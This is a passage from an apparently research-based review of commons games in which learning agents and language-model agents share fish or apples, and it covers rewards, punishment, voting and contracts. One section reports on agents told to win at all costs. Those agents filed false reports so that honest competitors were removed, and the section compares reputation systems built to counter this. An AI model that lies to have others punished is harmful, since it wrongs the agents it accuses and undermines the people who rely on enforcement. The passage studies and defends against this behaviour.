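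The researcher should also ask each agent to forecast the reserve and the others' requests. Asking before the agent decides could make it think ahead, so the researcher should ask a separate copy of the model that has read the same prompt. An agent that predicts the reserve correctly, expects its partners to hold back and still takes too much is putting itself or the present first. If an agent predicts large requests from the others and holds back only with the programs, its expectations are more likely the cause of its overharvesting.

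These changes give 24 combinations. Running each one ten times would take 240 runs per model, four times as many as each model played in the original study. Gemini's results suggest that the whole set would have to be run at both low and high reasoning effort, because a model may overharvest for different reasons at each level.

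## Can agents be built to hold back, and do they still do so with strangers?

Designers can change a language model's goals through its prompt and a reinforcement-learning agent's goals through its reward. RAWL·E added a bonus to the reward for helping the worst-off, in a game where the food couldn't run out. In games where food can run out, researchers have tried other rewards and other ways of learning. Several of these lead agents to hold back among partners they trained with, but some of the most restrained agents do badly with strangers.

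### Disliking being ahead and disliking being behind

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes. They adapted a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, which explains why people in laboratory games often give up money to avoid or punish unfairness. In a group of N agents, agent i earns rᵢ but learns from

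Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents j. The first sum measures how far others are ahead of the agent, and the second how far it is ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues call these dislikes envy and guilt for short, and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Agents eat at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would make little sense. They instead compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

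eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number that sets the speed of fading.

Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 15 and the other four have 5 each. A guilt penalty would subtract 0.05/4 × 40 = 0.5 points per step from the leader's reward. An envy penalty would subtract 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 points per step from the reward of an agent with 5.

The guilt weight of 0.05 has more effect than its size suggests, because each apple stays in the running total for a while. If γλ were 0.95 (a value chosen for illustration), one apple would add 1 to the total at the first step, 0.95 at the next, 0.95² at the one after that, and so on, for a sum of 20. An agent that stayed ahead of everyone would therefore lose 20 × 0.05 = 1 point for that apple, which cancels the reward for eating it.

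As in HarvestPatch, an agent can also spend 1 point to fine another agent 50. An envious agent that fines the leader drops to a running total of 4, then loses another 3.75 points for being one behind each of the remaining three agents. It loses 4.75 points in total on that step, compared with 12.5 if it had not issued the fine. A selfish agent gets no immediate return on the point it spends.

Hughes and colleagues found that guilt helped only a little in the orchard, even when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, even when only one agent was envious and the other four were selfish. The envious agent fined agents that picked too much, so overharvesting hurt them immediately, long before the orchard ran bare.

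Guilt is a poor guide in an orchard because agents feel it when they are ahead, whether or not they are overharvesting. An agent alone in a dense patch can get ahead without doing any harm, while five agents that strip the orchard at the same speed feel no guilt because none of them is ahead. Guilt works better in Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, because an agent that is ahead can close the gap by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two ended up cleaning regularly. Envy didn't help there, since a fine can discourage eating but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

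The timing of the penalty matters too. When the researchers delayed it, guilt no longer helped in Clean Up, and envious agents no longer policed the orchard effectively. The new reward therefore seems to make up for some of the agents' lack of foresight by penalising them immediately for behaviour whose damage comes later.

Envy can save the orchard, but the fines used up a large part of what the group gained from the extra apples. Hughes and colleagues also put pairs of agents in separate rooms, where the poorer one could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples from it.

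### Setting a target for what others get

McKee and colleagues let the designer choose how much an agent should want others to have. Social psychologists call this preference social value orientation. The agent compares its own reward with the average reward of the others and expresses the ratio as an angle:

θ = arctan(others' average / own reward).

If it earns as much as the others do on average, the angle is 45°. If it earns twice as much, the angle is about 27°, and if it earns nothing while they eat, the angle is 90°. The agent has a target angle and learns from

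U = r − w · |target − θ|,

where w sets how much the target matters. An agent with a target of 90° wants everything to go to the others. One with a target of 0° counts as selfish, although by this formula it also loses reward when others earn something.

They trained populations of 30 agents on HarvestPatch, where a patch dies once its last apple is gone, and drew five agents at random for each episode. All the agents had the same target in the 12 uniform populations, while targets varied around an average in the 80 mixed ones. The table gives the equality score and the average total return, which is apparently summed over all 30 agents.

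| Targets in the population | Total return | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 | 0.90 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 | 0.94 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

Agents in the selfish populations ruined their patches fairly equally, which illustrates why guilt has little effect in an orchard, where there is little inequality to trigger it. The uniformly altruistic populations earned by far the most, but a few agents collected most of it. Altruists can't all give up apples for others, because someone has to eat them, so most held back while a few specialised in eating.

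To take account of this inequality, McKee and colleagues compared the return of the median agent. It averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones, so they concluded that diversity helps. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the mixed populations include averages of 60° and 75°, which have no uniform counterpart, while a third of the uniform populations are the very unequal altruists. At an average of 45°, where both kinds exist, the mixed populations earned 15% more in total, which is well within the variation among them, and their returns were no more equal. Testing a uniform population with a target of 75° would show whether the gain comes from diversity or from caring a lot about others while still wanting something for oneself.

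The evidence that the target changes behaviour is stronger. In one successful mixed population, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch. They also stayed farther from other agents, which spread the picking over more patches.

### Taking account of how partners learn

Duque and colleagues kept the agent's reward selfish and changed how it learns. Their method, Advantage Alignment, starts from the fact that the other agents are learning too. If an agent's behaviour changes what pays for its partners, it also changes what they will do later. For two agents, the method works as follows:

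1. The agent estimates its advantage A, which is how much better the current step turned out for it than it could expect on average in that situation.
2. It estimates the same quantity, B, for its partner.
3. It adds up its own earlier advantages, giving recent ones more weight. This sum, P, is positive if their dealings have gone well for it so far.
4. It makes its action more or less likely in proportion to A + cPB, where ordinary learning would use A alone. The weight c is for the designer to set.

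Suppose that leaving an apple gives A = −1 and B = 1, with c = 1. If dealings have gone well and P is 2, the result is −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent becomes more likely to leave the apple next time. If they have gone badly and P is −2, the result is −3, so the agent becomes less likely to do so. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learn a strategy close to tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate first and then copy the partner's last move.

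The derivation assumes that partners pursue their own reward and choose an action more often the more reward it brings. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes when the agents are already at an equilibrium. They present this as a sign of stability, but it is a limitation in harvest games, where emptying the lake at once is also an equilibrium. The method can steer agents while they are still learning, but in theory it does nothing to change the behavior of a group that has already settled on emptying the lake.

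Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 in open Commons Harvest, compared with 1 for the selfish reference agent. The score comes from two test scenarios in which five copies of the trained agent shared an orchard with two exploiters. Ordinary PPO agents scored 0.94, and PPO agents trained on the group's summed reward scored 0.39.

The figure of 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The test also partly resembled training, in which five current copies had played alongside two older versions of themselves. The test used the same five-to-two split, although the exploiters were new.

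The kind of agent that emerged depended on the weight c. At 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. At 1, agents each guarded a bush, fired at anyone who approached and ate with moderate restraint. At 2, they moved around in a fixed rotation and left some apples on every bush. The rotating agents earned the most as a group when they played among themselves, but greedy strangers took advantage of them and they did badly in the test. The agents that guarded bushes earned the famous score. Like the armed agent in the 2017 orchard, they could hold back partly because they kept others out.

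### Does a changed reward assume the answer?

Hughes and colleagues want to explain how selfish agents come to cooperate. They object to training agents on the group's total reward because, in their view, it assumes the altruism they want to explain. A critic could say much the same about building in guilt and envy. Hughes and colleagues respond that many people have such preferences, so it is worth finding out what they lead to. They leave open whether evolving agents would acquire these preferences without help.

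Designers choose the reward of every trained agent, even when that reward is purely selfish. If guilt, a target angle or a different learning rule keeps a shared resource from running out, an engineer can use it without explaining how it might arise by itself or claiming that it would.

But that reply covers only the agents the engineer controls, and a company can't set the rewards of a competitor's agents. Even its own agents may be unable to compute their new reward once deployed, because envy and guilt depend on knowing what everyone else earned. An agent that has finished learning can act without that information, but it then relies on habits it formed with its training partners, which may not suit the partners it meets later.

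### Testing with strangers

Melting Pot was built to test how agents behave with strangers. Agapiou and colleagues explain that researchers who test agents only with their training partners may mistake agents that have adapted to one another for agents that can cooperate. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car maker that can't know whether its cars will make up a small minority of the traffic or most of it.

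Researchers may train their agents on a game's map and rules as much as they like. For the test, Melting Pot adds background agents that the trained ones have never met, and nobody learns any further. The designers give each background agent a particular habit, such as cleaning the river only when others are cleaning. There are three kinds of test:

- In resident mode, the trained agents are the majority and a few strangers join them.
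- In visitor mode, the trained agents are the minority and have to cope with the strangers' habits.
- In universalization mode, every player is a copy of one trained agent. An agent that has learned to eat while somebody else cleans will fail this test.

The main score is the trained agents' average return, excluding the background agents. By that measure, agents trained on their group's total reward did worse overall than selfish ones. Some had learned only how to cooperate with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only those trained on the group's total reward did clearly better than agents acting at random.

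The strangers, or background agents, usually earned more alongside agents with a shared reward than alongside selfish ones. An agent can therefore score poorly for behaviour that benefits others. Leibo and colleagues suggest also reporting the background agents' returns and how equal those returns are, which seems essential if the test is meant to assess safety.

The 2023 Melting Pot contest shows that a high score can be a poor measure of cooperation. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, teams could practise on 22 test scenarios and then faced 51 new ones. The games were Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, a prisoner's dilemma and a game about claiming territory, but not Commons Harvest. One of the top six teams, Marlshmallows, submitted fixed, hand-written rules that involved no learning.

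In the territory game, the team's agents opened with an agreed series of turns and shots. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform it as a stranger and attacked it. In Clean Up, the team's agents lined up along a wall, and the two nearest the water began to clean. These two left to eat once they had recently seen two or three others in the river. When the strangers were agents that clean when somebody else does, they ended up doing the cleaning while the team's agents ate.

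A second team wanted its agents to recognise one another in Allelopathic Harvest by turning blue, an unpopular colour. But the team mixed up the codes for red and blue, noticed the mistake on the last day of the contest, and did poorly in that game.

These agents cooperated, but mainly with their own side. This was a sensible way to win because the contest scored them only on their own returns. A company that wanted its agents to earn as much as possible might do the same.

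### Language models in mixed company

Most GovSim groups are five copies of one model, so each agent's partners tend to reason the way it does. The greedy newcomer from the previous section was also a copy of GPT-4o, but its instructions made it a stranger to the other four. The resource survived in three fewer runs out of 15 with the newcomer than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

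The equality score fell from 94.4 to 71.7 out of 100. In a group of five, a score of 71.7 would result if one agent took 48% of the harvest and the other four shared the rest equally. At 94.4, that agent would take 26%. These scores are averages, so individual groups may have divided their harvests differently. Even where the resource survived, that could have been because four agents held back while a newcomer took more.

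Few harvest experiments have mixed different models. In the one by Curvo and colleagues, the lone GPT-4o-mini agent stopped overfishing after a single discussion. That experiment used only the fishery, where GPT-4o's groups also survived with the greedy newcomer, so it doesn't show that a group can correct an ignorant member but not a greedy one. To compare the two cases, a researcher would have to place an ignorant agent and a greedy one in the same group and story and track their catches each month.

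The simulation of 512 users who copied successful strategies also mixed models from three companies, but it wasn't designed to separate the effect of mixing models from the effects of group size and selfish instructions. Outside harvest games, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) presents a contest that applies Melting Pot's principle to language-model agents, focusing on whether they keep cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

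A useful harvest version would put one copy of each model among four copies of another, in every combination, and report how much each side caught. A model that keeps the fish from running out when it plays with its own copies might be easily exploited by other models, or might exploit them.

### Restraint that others can exploit

Suppose four agents want to protect the lake with room for 100 tonnes, and a fifth may not. The table compares two simple rules the four could follow. In the first column of results, the fifth agent takes 30 tonnes every month and the other four know this in advance. In the second, it takes 20 tonnes once by mistake.

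| Rule the four follow | The fifth takes 30 every month | The fifth takes 20 once by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cut back as far as the lake needs | The lake stays full. In a year, the fifth gets 360 tonnes and the others 60 each. | The lake is full again after one month of smaller catches. |
| Take 10, then copy the largest catch of the month before | The lake is empty in the second month. | The lake is empty in the second month. |

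Agents that always cut back save the lake, but they also reward the exploiter for continuing. The agents that moved in rotation through Commons Harvest had this weakness, and so did Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents, which succeeded only when the whole group was made up of them.

Copying makes exploitation unprofitable. The fifth agent gets 30 tonnes in the first month and about 12 in the second, when all five ask for 30 and only 60 are left. It could have had 120 in a year by taking 10 a month, so an agent that foresees the response has good reason not to overfish. But the rule can also empty the lake after an honest mistake. If one agent accidentally takes 20 tonnes instead of 10, the lake holds only 80 the next month, and the other four agents empty it by taking 20 each.

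A more forgiving rule, such as retaliating only after two large catches or taking only slightly more than usual in response, makes a single error less likely to cause collapse, but it also makes exploitation easier. How forgiving an agent should be depends on how common mistakes and exploiters are, and an agent among strangers may not know either.

In the lake game, retaliation hurts everybody, because fishers can only choose how much to catch. They can't single out an offender unless the rules let them. In the orchard game, an agent guarding a bush can turn away one that takes too much without punishing the others.

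## Which rules and penalties stop overharvesting?

If the rules let fishers fine or remove an offender, they don't have to punish the offender by emptying the lake. Ostrom's work suggests which rules to try. Communities that looked after a shared resource well tended to decide who could harvest and when, give users a say in the limits, watch one another's catches, and punish a first offence lightly and later ones more severely.

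AI researchers have tried versions of most of these. Agents have voted on limits, reported offenders and learned to take turns. Researchers have given less attention to penalties that grow with each offence. In Allelopathic Harvest, a second hit from the beam penalizes the target more than the first, but the two experiments with language models below use a fixed fine and permanent removal.

### How large must a fine be?

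In the five-agent lake, an agent that takes one extra tonne comes out 0.6 tonnes ahead, because its own share of next month's loss is only 0.4 tonnes. Suppose the group fines it F tonnes for each extra tonne, but detects overharvesting only with probability q. Restraint pays at least as well if

qF ≥ 1 − δg/N,

where g is the growth factor, N the number of agents and δ the discount factor. The table gives the smallest sufficient fine, in tonnes per extra tonne, for agents that value all months equally.

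| Chance of detection | 5 agents | 20 agents | Known last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 5% | 12 | 18 | 20 |

The last column also applies to an agent that never considers next month, because such an agent ignores the 0.4 tonnes it will lose. A fine can still stop it because the fine is immediate.

The required fine rises by half when the group quadruples, but it doubles when the chance of detection halves. At a 5% chance of detection, an agent caught taking 10 extra tonnes would owe 120 tonnes, as much as a careful agent catches in a year. Raising the fine further does nothing if the agent can't pay, so the group would need better monitoring or another kind of penalty.

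The group can instead remove an agent from the lake for overfishing. An agent that normally catches 10 tonnes a month loses 110 tonnes if it is removed after January, so a 10% chance of removal is enough to outweigh a gain of 10 extra tonnes. If it is removed after November, it loses only December's 10 tonnes, and even certain removal only cancels the gain. The threat is therefore weakest near a known end, when agents also have the least reason to save fish.

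### Voting on a limit and punishing offenders

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, combined punishment with voting in a village of ten fishers. Their lake holds up to 300 fish and regrows logistically, but nobody tells the agents the regrowth rule. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing. Its catch grows with its effort and with the stock, and it eats a fixed number of fish.
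2. Agents can punish one another.
3. Agents see how well some of the others are doing and can learn from them.
4. Each agent proposes a rule for the village, and the village adopts one.

An agent starves if its savings fall below zero. A run ends at the first death or when the fish run out, so both overharvesting and fishing too little can shorten it.

The researchers first ran the village with simple programs as the agents. Each program proposes a cap on an agent's catch, and the village adopts the median. A program sometimes inspects a random neighbour and fines it, usually 10 fish, if it caught more than the cap. Programs tend to copy the strategies of neighbours with higher payoffs. When the researchers switched punishment off after round 15, cooperation broke down and the stock shrank faster than in villages that kept punishment.

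Unlike a fine per fish, a flat fine doesn't discourage an agent that is going to break the rule anyway from taking a lot. If programs inspect half the time and punish half the offenders they find, an offender has about a 22% chance of a fine each round. It loses 2.2 fish to fines on average, whether it exceeded the cap by one fish or by ten.

The cap can also be too high. Gupta and colleagues use a growth rate of 0.2 for their harsh environment, which makes the maximum sustainable yield 15 fish a round, or 1.5 per agent. Even the agents they call altruistic start with caps between 4 and 8. A village could therefore adopt the median of these caps, obey it perfectly and still run out of fish, unless its members learn to lower the cap in time.

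Altruistic programs lasted longer than selfish ones in the harsh environment. It's hard to tell whether this was because of smaller catches or punishment, because the paper is inconsistent about how often each type punishes. According to the text, altruistic programs punish more than selfish ones, but the list of settings gives altruistic programs a punishment probability of at most 10%, compared with 40% to 50% for selfish ones.

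### What language models did with the vote

Language-model agents write the rule as a sentence instead of a number. Each agent proposes one, all vote, and the program announces the winner word for word. The agents then judge for themselves who has broken the rule and whom to punish. They see others' efforts and savings but don't automatically copy anyone. Each agent starts with a one-line attitude, such as preserving the lake for future generations or taking as much as possible before others do.

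Gupta and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds in each condition. In the rich environment, where the growth rate is 0.6, DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model and often reached round 50. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds, whatever attitude they began with. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival there, and the mix of attitudes explained 2%. Smaller models often did better with selfish attitudes, because altruistic agents sometimes fished too little and starved.

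The models differed less in the harsh environment, where GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were the only pair that differed significantly. The larger models lasted longer when they began as altruists, while the smaller ones failed early either way.

The adopted rules may explain part of DeepSeek-R1's lead, because a group that lowers its limit earlier has more fish left to protect. In the paper's examples from the rich environment, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began by recommending full effort. DeepSeek-R1 had cut this to 0.6 by round 10, whereas GPT-4o recommended 0.9 or lower at round 10 and reached 0.6 only at round 30. The paper's text describes GPT-4o's targets as nearly unchanged, which doesn't fit these examples.

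The researchers then removed the vote, the information about neighbours' success, or both, for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups with only the vote lasted 27.1 rounds on average, groups with only the information about neighbours 17.6, and groups with neither 16.2. The overall average of 21.0 implies about 23 rounds for groups with both. Voting therefore seems to have helped the most, and seeing neighbours' success may have done some harm, perhaps because the most successful agent at a given moment is often taking too much. GPT-4o was an exception, as its groups lasted 16.7 rounds with voting alone, compared with an average of 32.3 for the other two models.

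The experiment is evidence that an explicit common rule helps language models. But all these versions allowed punishment, so we don't know whether the models would have followed the rule without the threat of a fine.

### When agents file false reports

Agents can also use penalties to hurt competitors that have done nothing wrong. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three settings, including a fishing game based on GovSim. Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, with a growth rate of 0.3. The fishery collapses if a harvest leaves fewer than 100 fish. Each agent can take up to 100 fish per round, and a game lasts 15 rounds.

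The maximum sustainable yield is 225 fish a round, which is about 56 each for four agents and 11 each for twenty. If each agent always takes 100, four agents destroy the fishery in the thirteenth harvest and twenty destroy it in the second. Agents therefore need some restraint in groups of every size, but much less in the smallest.

Half the agents in each game are bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt trained some of these on bad advice and insecure code, which have nothing to do with fishing. They prompted others to win at all costs, in some versions with a hint or an open instruction to misuse the reports. Any agent can report any other, and the penalty is removal for the rest of the game. The researchers compared five ways of acting on reports:

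- Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
- Checked has a small language model examine the accused agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if the model confirms the report.
- Backfire does the same, but also removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- RepVote gives each reporter a reliability score. An agent's reports add its score to a total against the accused, and a check takes place only when that total reaches 2/3.
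- EscRepVote works like RepVote, but each further false report carries a heavier penalty weight than the last and so takes more true reports to offset.

In RepVote, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reliability of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, so it can trigger a check alone. One rejected report lowers its score to 1/2, and it needs two confirmed reports to get back to 2/3. EscRepVote replaces f with k(1 + 2 + … + f). With k = 3, one rejected report lowers the score to 1/3, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to recover. Under RepVote, an agent can keep some influence indefinitely by mixing true reports with false ones, but EscRepVote's growing penalty eventually outweighs the true reports.

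The table shows how well each method singled out rule-breakers in the fishing game. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| Method | Trained on bad advice or code | Told to win at all costs | Also given a hint to misuse reports | Openly told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
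| Backfire | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

Even the naive method worked fairly well in the first column, because those bad agents mostly reported truthfully when they fished. They filed many false reports in the other two settings, where agents competed to market products or answer chatbot users. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that even a misaligned fisher has a selfish reason to report an overharvester, because overharvesting leaves it fewer fish. But the fisher would also have more fish if the group removed a careful neighbour, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the honesty.

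The prompted agents accused others indiscriminately. Under the naive method, false reports from agents told only to win removed most of the community within three rounds. Checking each report helped a little, but a liar could try again the next round. Backfire stopped repeated lies most effectively when agents lied often. But it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake, and it did worse than random in one of the chatbot tests. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad actor, so it is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of liar to expect.

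These scores depend on who leaves, not on whether the fish survive. A method could save the stock by removing half the community and so reducing demand, and it would look successful if only fish were counted, much as the time-out beam did in the 2017 orchard. A method could also identify offenders perfectly but too late to save the fish. The fishing rules set no numerical limit. They ask agents to fish sustainably, treat fish well and report honestly, and another language model decides after the game who has broken them. With a catch limit, overharvesting could be detected by arithmetic, and the language model would judge only the other rules.

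### Learning from public punishments

When no written rule is available, agents can learn what their group disapproves of by watching whom it punishes, as in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021). Every agent sees every sanction, but each learns separately. A classifier inside the agent uses these examples to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and the agent has a built-in motivation to punish disapproved behaviour. Social norms emerged in groups that contained such agents.

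A public record of fines might help with a problem in the human experiments by Janssen, Ostrom and their co-authors, where a player who lost tokens couldn't tell what the offence had been. One fine explains little, but from a record of hundreds, agents could see that most came after an agent picked the last apple in a patch. Agents also wouldn't have to reveal their rewards or strategies.

But the classifier learns what the group punishes, whether or not it harms the resource. If early sanctions happen to fall on agents that wear the wrong colour or harvest too little, the group may learn to keep punishing those agents. Vinitsky and colleagues call the norms potentially beneficial and studied the conditions under which they help.

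### Contracts that compensate the others

With a contract, agents can settle the penalty before anyone harvests. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) makes the case for this approach with reinforcement-learning agents. The lake example shows how a contract could work:

1. One agent proposes that anyone who takes more than 10 tonnes from a full lake must pay each of the other four 0.4 tonnes per extra tonne.
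2. The contract takes effect only if all five accept it.
3. After each harvest, a program compares the catches with the limit and transfers any payments.

An agent that takes an extra tonne then gains 1 tonne now, loses 0.4 next month and pays 1.6 to the others, for a net loss of 1 tonne. The payments exactly cover what the others lose. Economists call this kind of charge, equal to the harm done to others, a Pigouvian tax. It is higher than the minimum fine of 0.6 because it compensates the victims as well as removing the temptation.

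Without the second step, an agent could refuse to sign and fish freely while the other four held back. If one refusal cancels the contract and the agents then empty the lake immediately, an agent that refuses gets 20 tonnes instead of 120. The group still needs accurate catch records and a way to collect payments from an agent that no longer wants to pay. If the program detects only half of all overharvesting, the payments have to double to compensate the others on average.

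### Taking turns without a penalty

Some groups overharvest because their members can't coordinate. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), Danassis, Erden and Faltings trained up to 64 fishers. Each fisher sees only its own last effort and income, not the stock or the other fishers, and chooses an effort between 0 and 1.

How hard this is depends on the natural stock S, which the lake reaches if nobody fishes. In the units of the model, N agents at full effort take a fraction N/(2S) of whatever is there. If this fraction is 1 or more, they empty the lake in one step, so the limit of immediate depletion is

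S = N/2.

When few fish are left, they multiply by about eʳ per step, where r is the growth rate. After a harvest at full effort, a fraction 1 − N/(2S) remains. The stock recovers if eʳ(1 − N/(2S)) is greater than 1, which gives the limit of sustainable harvesting:

S = eʳN / (2(eʳ − 1)).

With r = 1, the two limits for ten agents are 5 and about 7.9. Above 7.9, the stock survives even if every agent fishes at full effort, though catches may be poor. Below 5, the agents can still save the stock by holding back, but it collapses if they all fish at full effort for a single step, so learning by trial and error is dangerous.

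Danassis and colleagues then showed all the agents the same number, which cycled through a fixed sequence. It carried no information about fish, and nobody told the agents how to use it. Four agents learned to fish in pairs: the first and third fished on odd numbers, and the second and fourth on even ones. Without the number, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. When two agents saw a cycle of three numbers, they took turns fishing on the first two and both rested on the third.

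The signal extended the range of stock sizes that agents could sustain by 46% on average and raised their total income by 258%. The income figure includes lakes that agents destroyed without the signal, where the largest gain was 3,306%. When fish were plentiful, the gain fell below 10%. The cycle didn't have to match the number of agents, which is useful when that number is unknown.

Unlike a fine, turn-taking does not stop an agent from fishing on another agent's day. Each agent still learns from its own income, so the convention may be vulnerable to a newcomer that ignores it. The result also depends on the learning algorithm. It held with PPO, but DDPG found no sustainable strategy with or without the signal.

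### Letting a program set the prices

*AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) adds a market to the same kind of fishery. Eight learning agents harvest four stocks, and another learning agent, the policymaker, sets the price they earn for each kind of fish. It bases the prices on the harvesters' efforts, the stocks, the buyers' budgets and an estimate of what buyers want. Its reward combines the harvesters' income, the buyers' benefit, fairness and the health of the stocks, so it can learn to make fishing a depleted stock less profitable.

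When fish were scarce, at least one stock ran out in 9.79% of episodes under ordinary market prices, which are set so that supply equals demand. The policymaker reduced this to 4.59% when it gave its four goals equal weight, and to 2.24% when its only goal was to protect the stocks. But the stocks that survived were often still in danger of running out. The worst-hit stock was on average 97.3% below its natural level under market prices, and 63.3% below it when protecting the stocks was the policymaker's only goal.

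In a version with more fish, the equal-weight policymaker lowered both the harvesters' income and the buyers' benefit by about 7%. It also left about 14% of the catch unsold, whereas the whole catch sells at market prices. When the policymaker's only goal was fish stocks, harvesters earned 31% less.

The learned prices differed from market prices by 170% to 437% on average, which would be unacceptable in most real markets. When the researchers added a penalty for large changes, the difference fell to between 17% and 20%, but the fish lost nearly all the benefit. The worst-hit stock was about 34% below its natural level at market prices, 28.7% below at prices learned without the penalty, and 33.6% below at prices learned with it. The researchers present the prices learned with the penalty as a modest nudge and report that the other goals hardly suffered.

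The paper also proves that market prices can lead even a sole owner to fish at full effort until the stock is gone. But its numerical example relies on extreme falls in buyers' spending. Buyers have to spend more than 47 times as much in the first month as in any later month, and a nearly as steep fall has to follow in the second. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so milder falls might also wipe out a stock, though the example doesn't show that they do.

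### Who pays for enforcement?

If one of the five agents takes 10 extra tonnes, each of the other four loses 4. Suppose preventing this takes effort worth 6 tonnes. Together the four would save 16 tonnes, but an agent that did this alone would give up 6 tonnes to save 4. Each would prefer that another agent do it, so enforcement is itself a social dilemma. The problem is worse in larger groups, because among 20 agents each would save only 1 tonne.

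The experiments mostly avoid this problem. Gupta and colleagues describe punishment as costly, but their list of settings gives its cost as zero. Ye and Steinhardt's agents give up nothing to report others, and the operator pays for the checks. In three of the four fishing conditions, EscRepVote used 6% to 40% more computing for checks than Checked did. The envious agents that Hughes and colleagues trained did give up reward to fine others, but only because the designers had made them dislike being behind. Repeating the village experiment with punishers losing two or three fish for each fine they impose would show whether language models still enforce their rule.

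A central rule-setter solves the problem of who bears the burden of enforcement by replacing many enforcers with one. But this comes close to assuming the answer, because the policymaker in the price study sees every stock and its designers reward it for keeping stocks healthy. It resembles the social planner from the theory, except that it can change only prices. The study shows that a well-informed agent with the right goal can learn to steer selfish harvesters, which is far from trivial, but it doesn't show how harvesters would come to have such an agent or why they would obey it.

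The assumption is reasonable where one organisation owns the resource and can exclude users that break the rules. It is much less reasonable where rival owners share the resource, or where the rule-setter can profit from it. Borah's misreporting kings controlled what the others knew about the pool and nearly always lied about it. Danassis and colleagues' policymaker protected the stocks even when it had noisy information about buyers and harvesters, but it had no catch of its own.

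## How far do the results apply to AI agents in real use?

Most resources that AI agents share in real use have an owner who can limit or charge each user, such as the company that runs a data service or a power network. Overfishing does so much damage in the lake because a large catch today leaves fewer fish to breed, but heavy use of many real resources doesn't reduce their later supply in this way.

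### Depletion or congestion?

The results of harvest games apply directly only to a resource with a stock that regrows more slowly when little is left, such as the fish in a lake. The damage from overfishing remains after the boats have gone, whereas a congested road recovers as soon as the cars leave.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of resources that AI agents might overuse together: a reservoir, a transmission line, and a daily allowance of credits for an API (an interface through which programs use a service). Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention compute capacity and rate-limited services. To compare these and two other cases with the lake, suppose the agents leave 10 units unused.

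| Resource | What the 10 units add later | Does a low stock slow the refill? |
|---|---|---|
| Fish in the lake | 20 tonnes next month, if there is room | Yes |
| Processor time on shared computers | Nothing | There is no stock |
| API credits that reset daily | 10 credits until the reset, then nothing | No |
| Request allowance that refills at a fixed rate | 10 requests, if there is room | No |
| Capacity on a transmission line | Nothing | There is no stock |
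| Water in a reservoir | About 10 units, if there is room | Usually not |
| Capacity of a web server | Nothing | There is no stock |
| Hours of volunteer software maintainers | Possibly more than 10 hours, if rested volunteers stay and recruit others | Possibly |

Nobody can store spare processor time. If agents submit too many jobs, a queue forms, and it clears once they stop submitting. Transmission lines and web servers are similar, except that an overload can also shut them down until somebody restores them.

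API credits are a stock that doesn't grow. When five agents share them, an agent that saves one credit can expect to get 0.2 credits back, while an agent that leaves a tonne of fish in the lake can expect 0.4 tonnes. The temptation to take too much is therefore stronger with credits, but the group has less to lose. The agents spend the same total whether or not they hold back, so the group is worse off only if the credits go to less valuable tasks or run out while tasks are half finished.

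A reservoir is more like the lake, because agents that drain it in spring will be short of water in summer. But its inflow depends mainly on the weather, which the water level doesn't affect.

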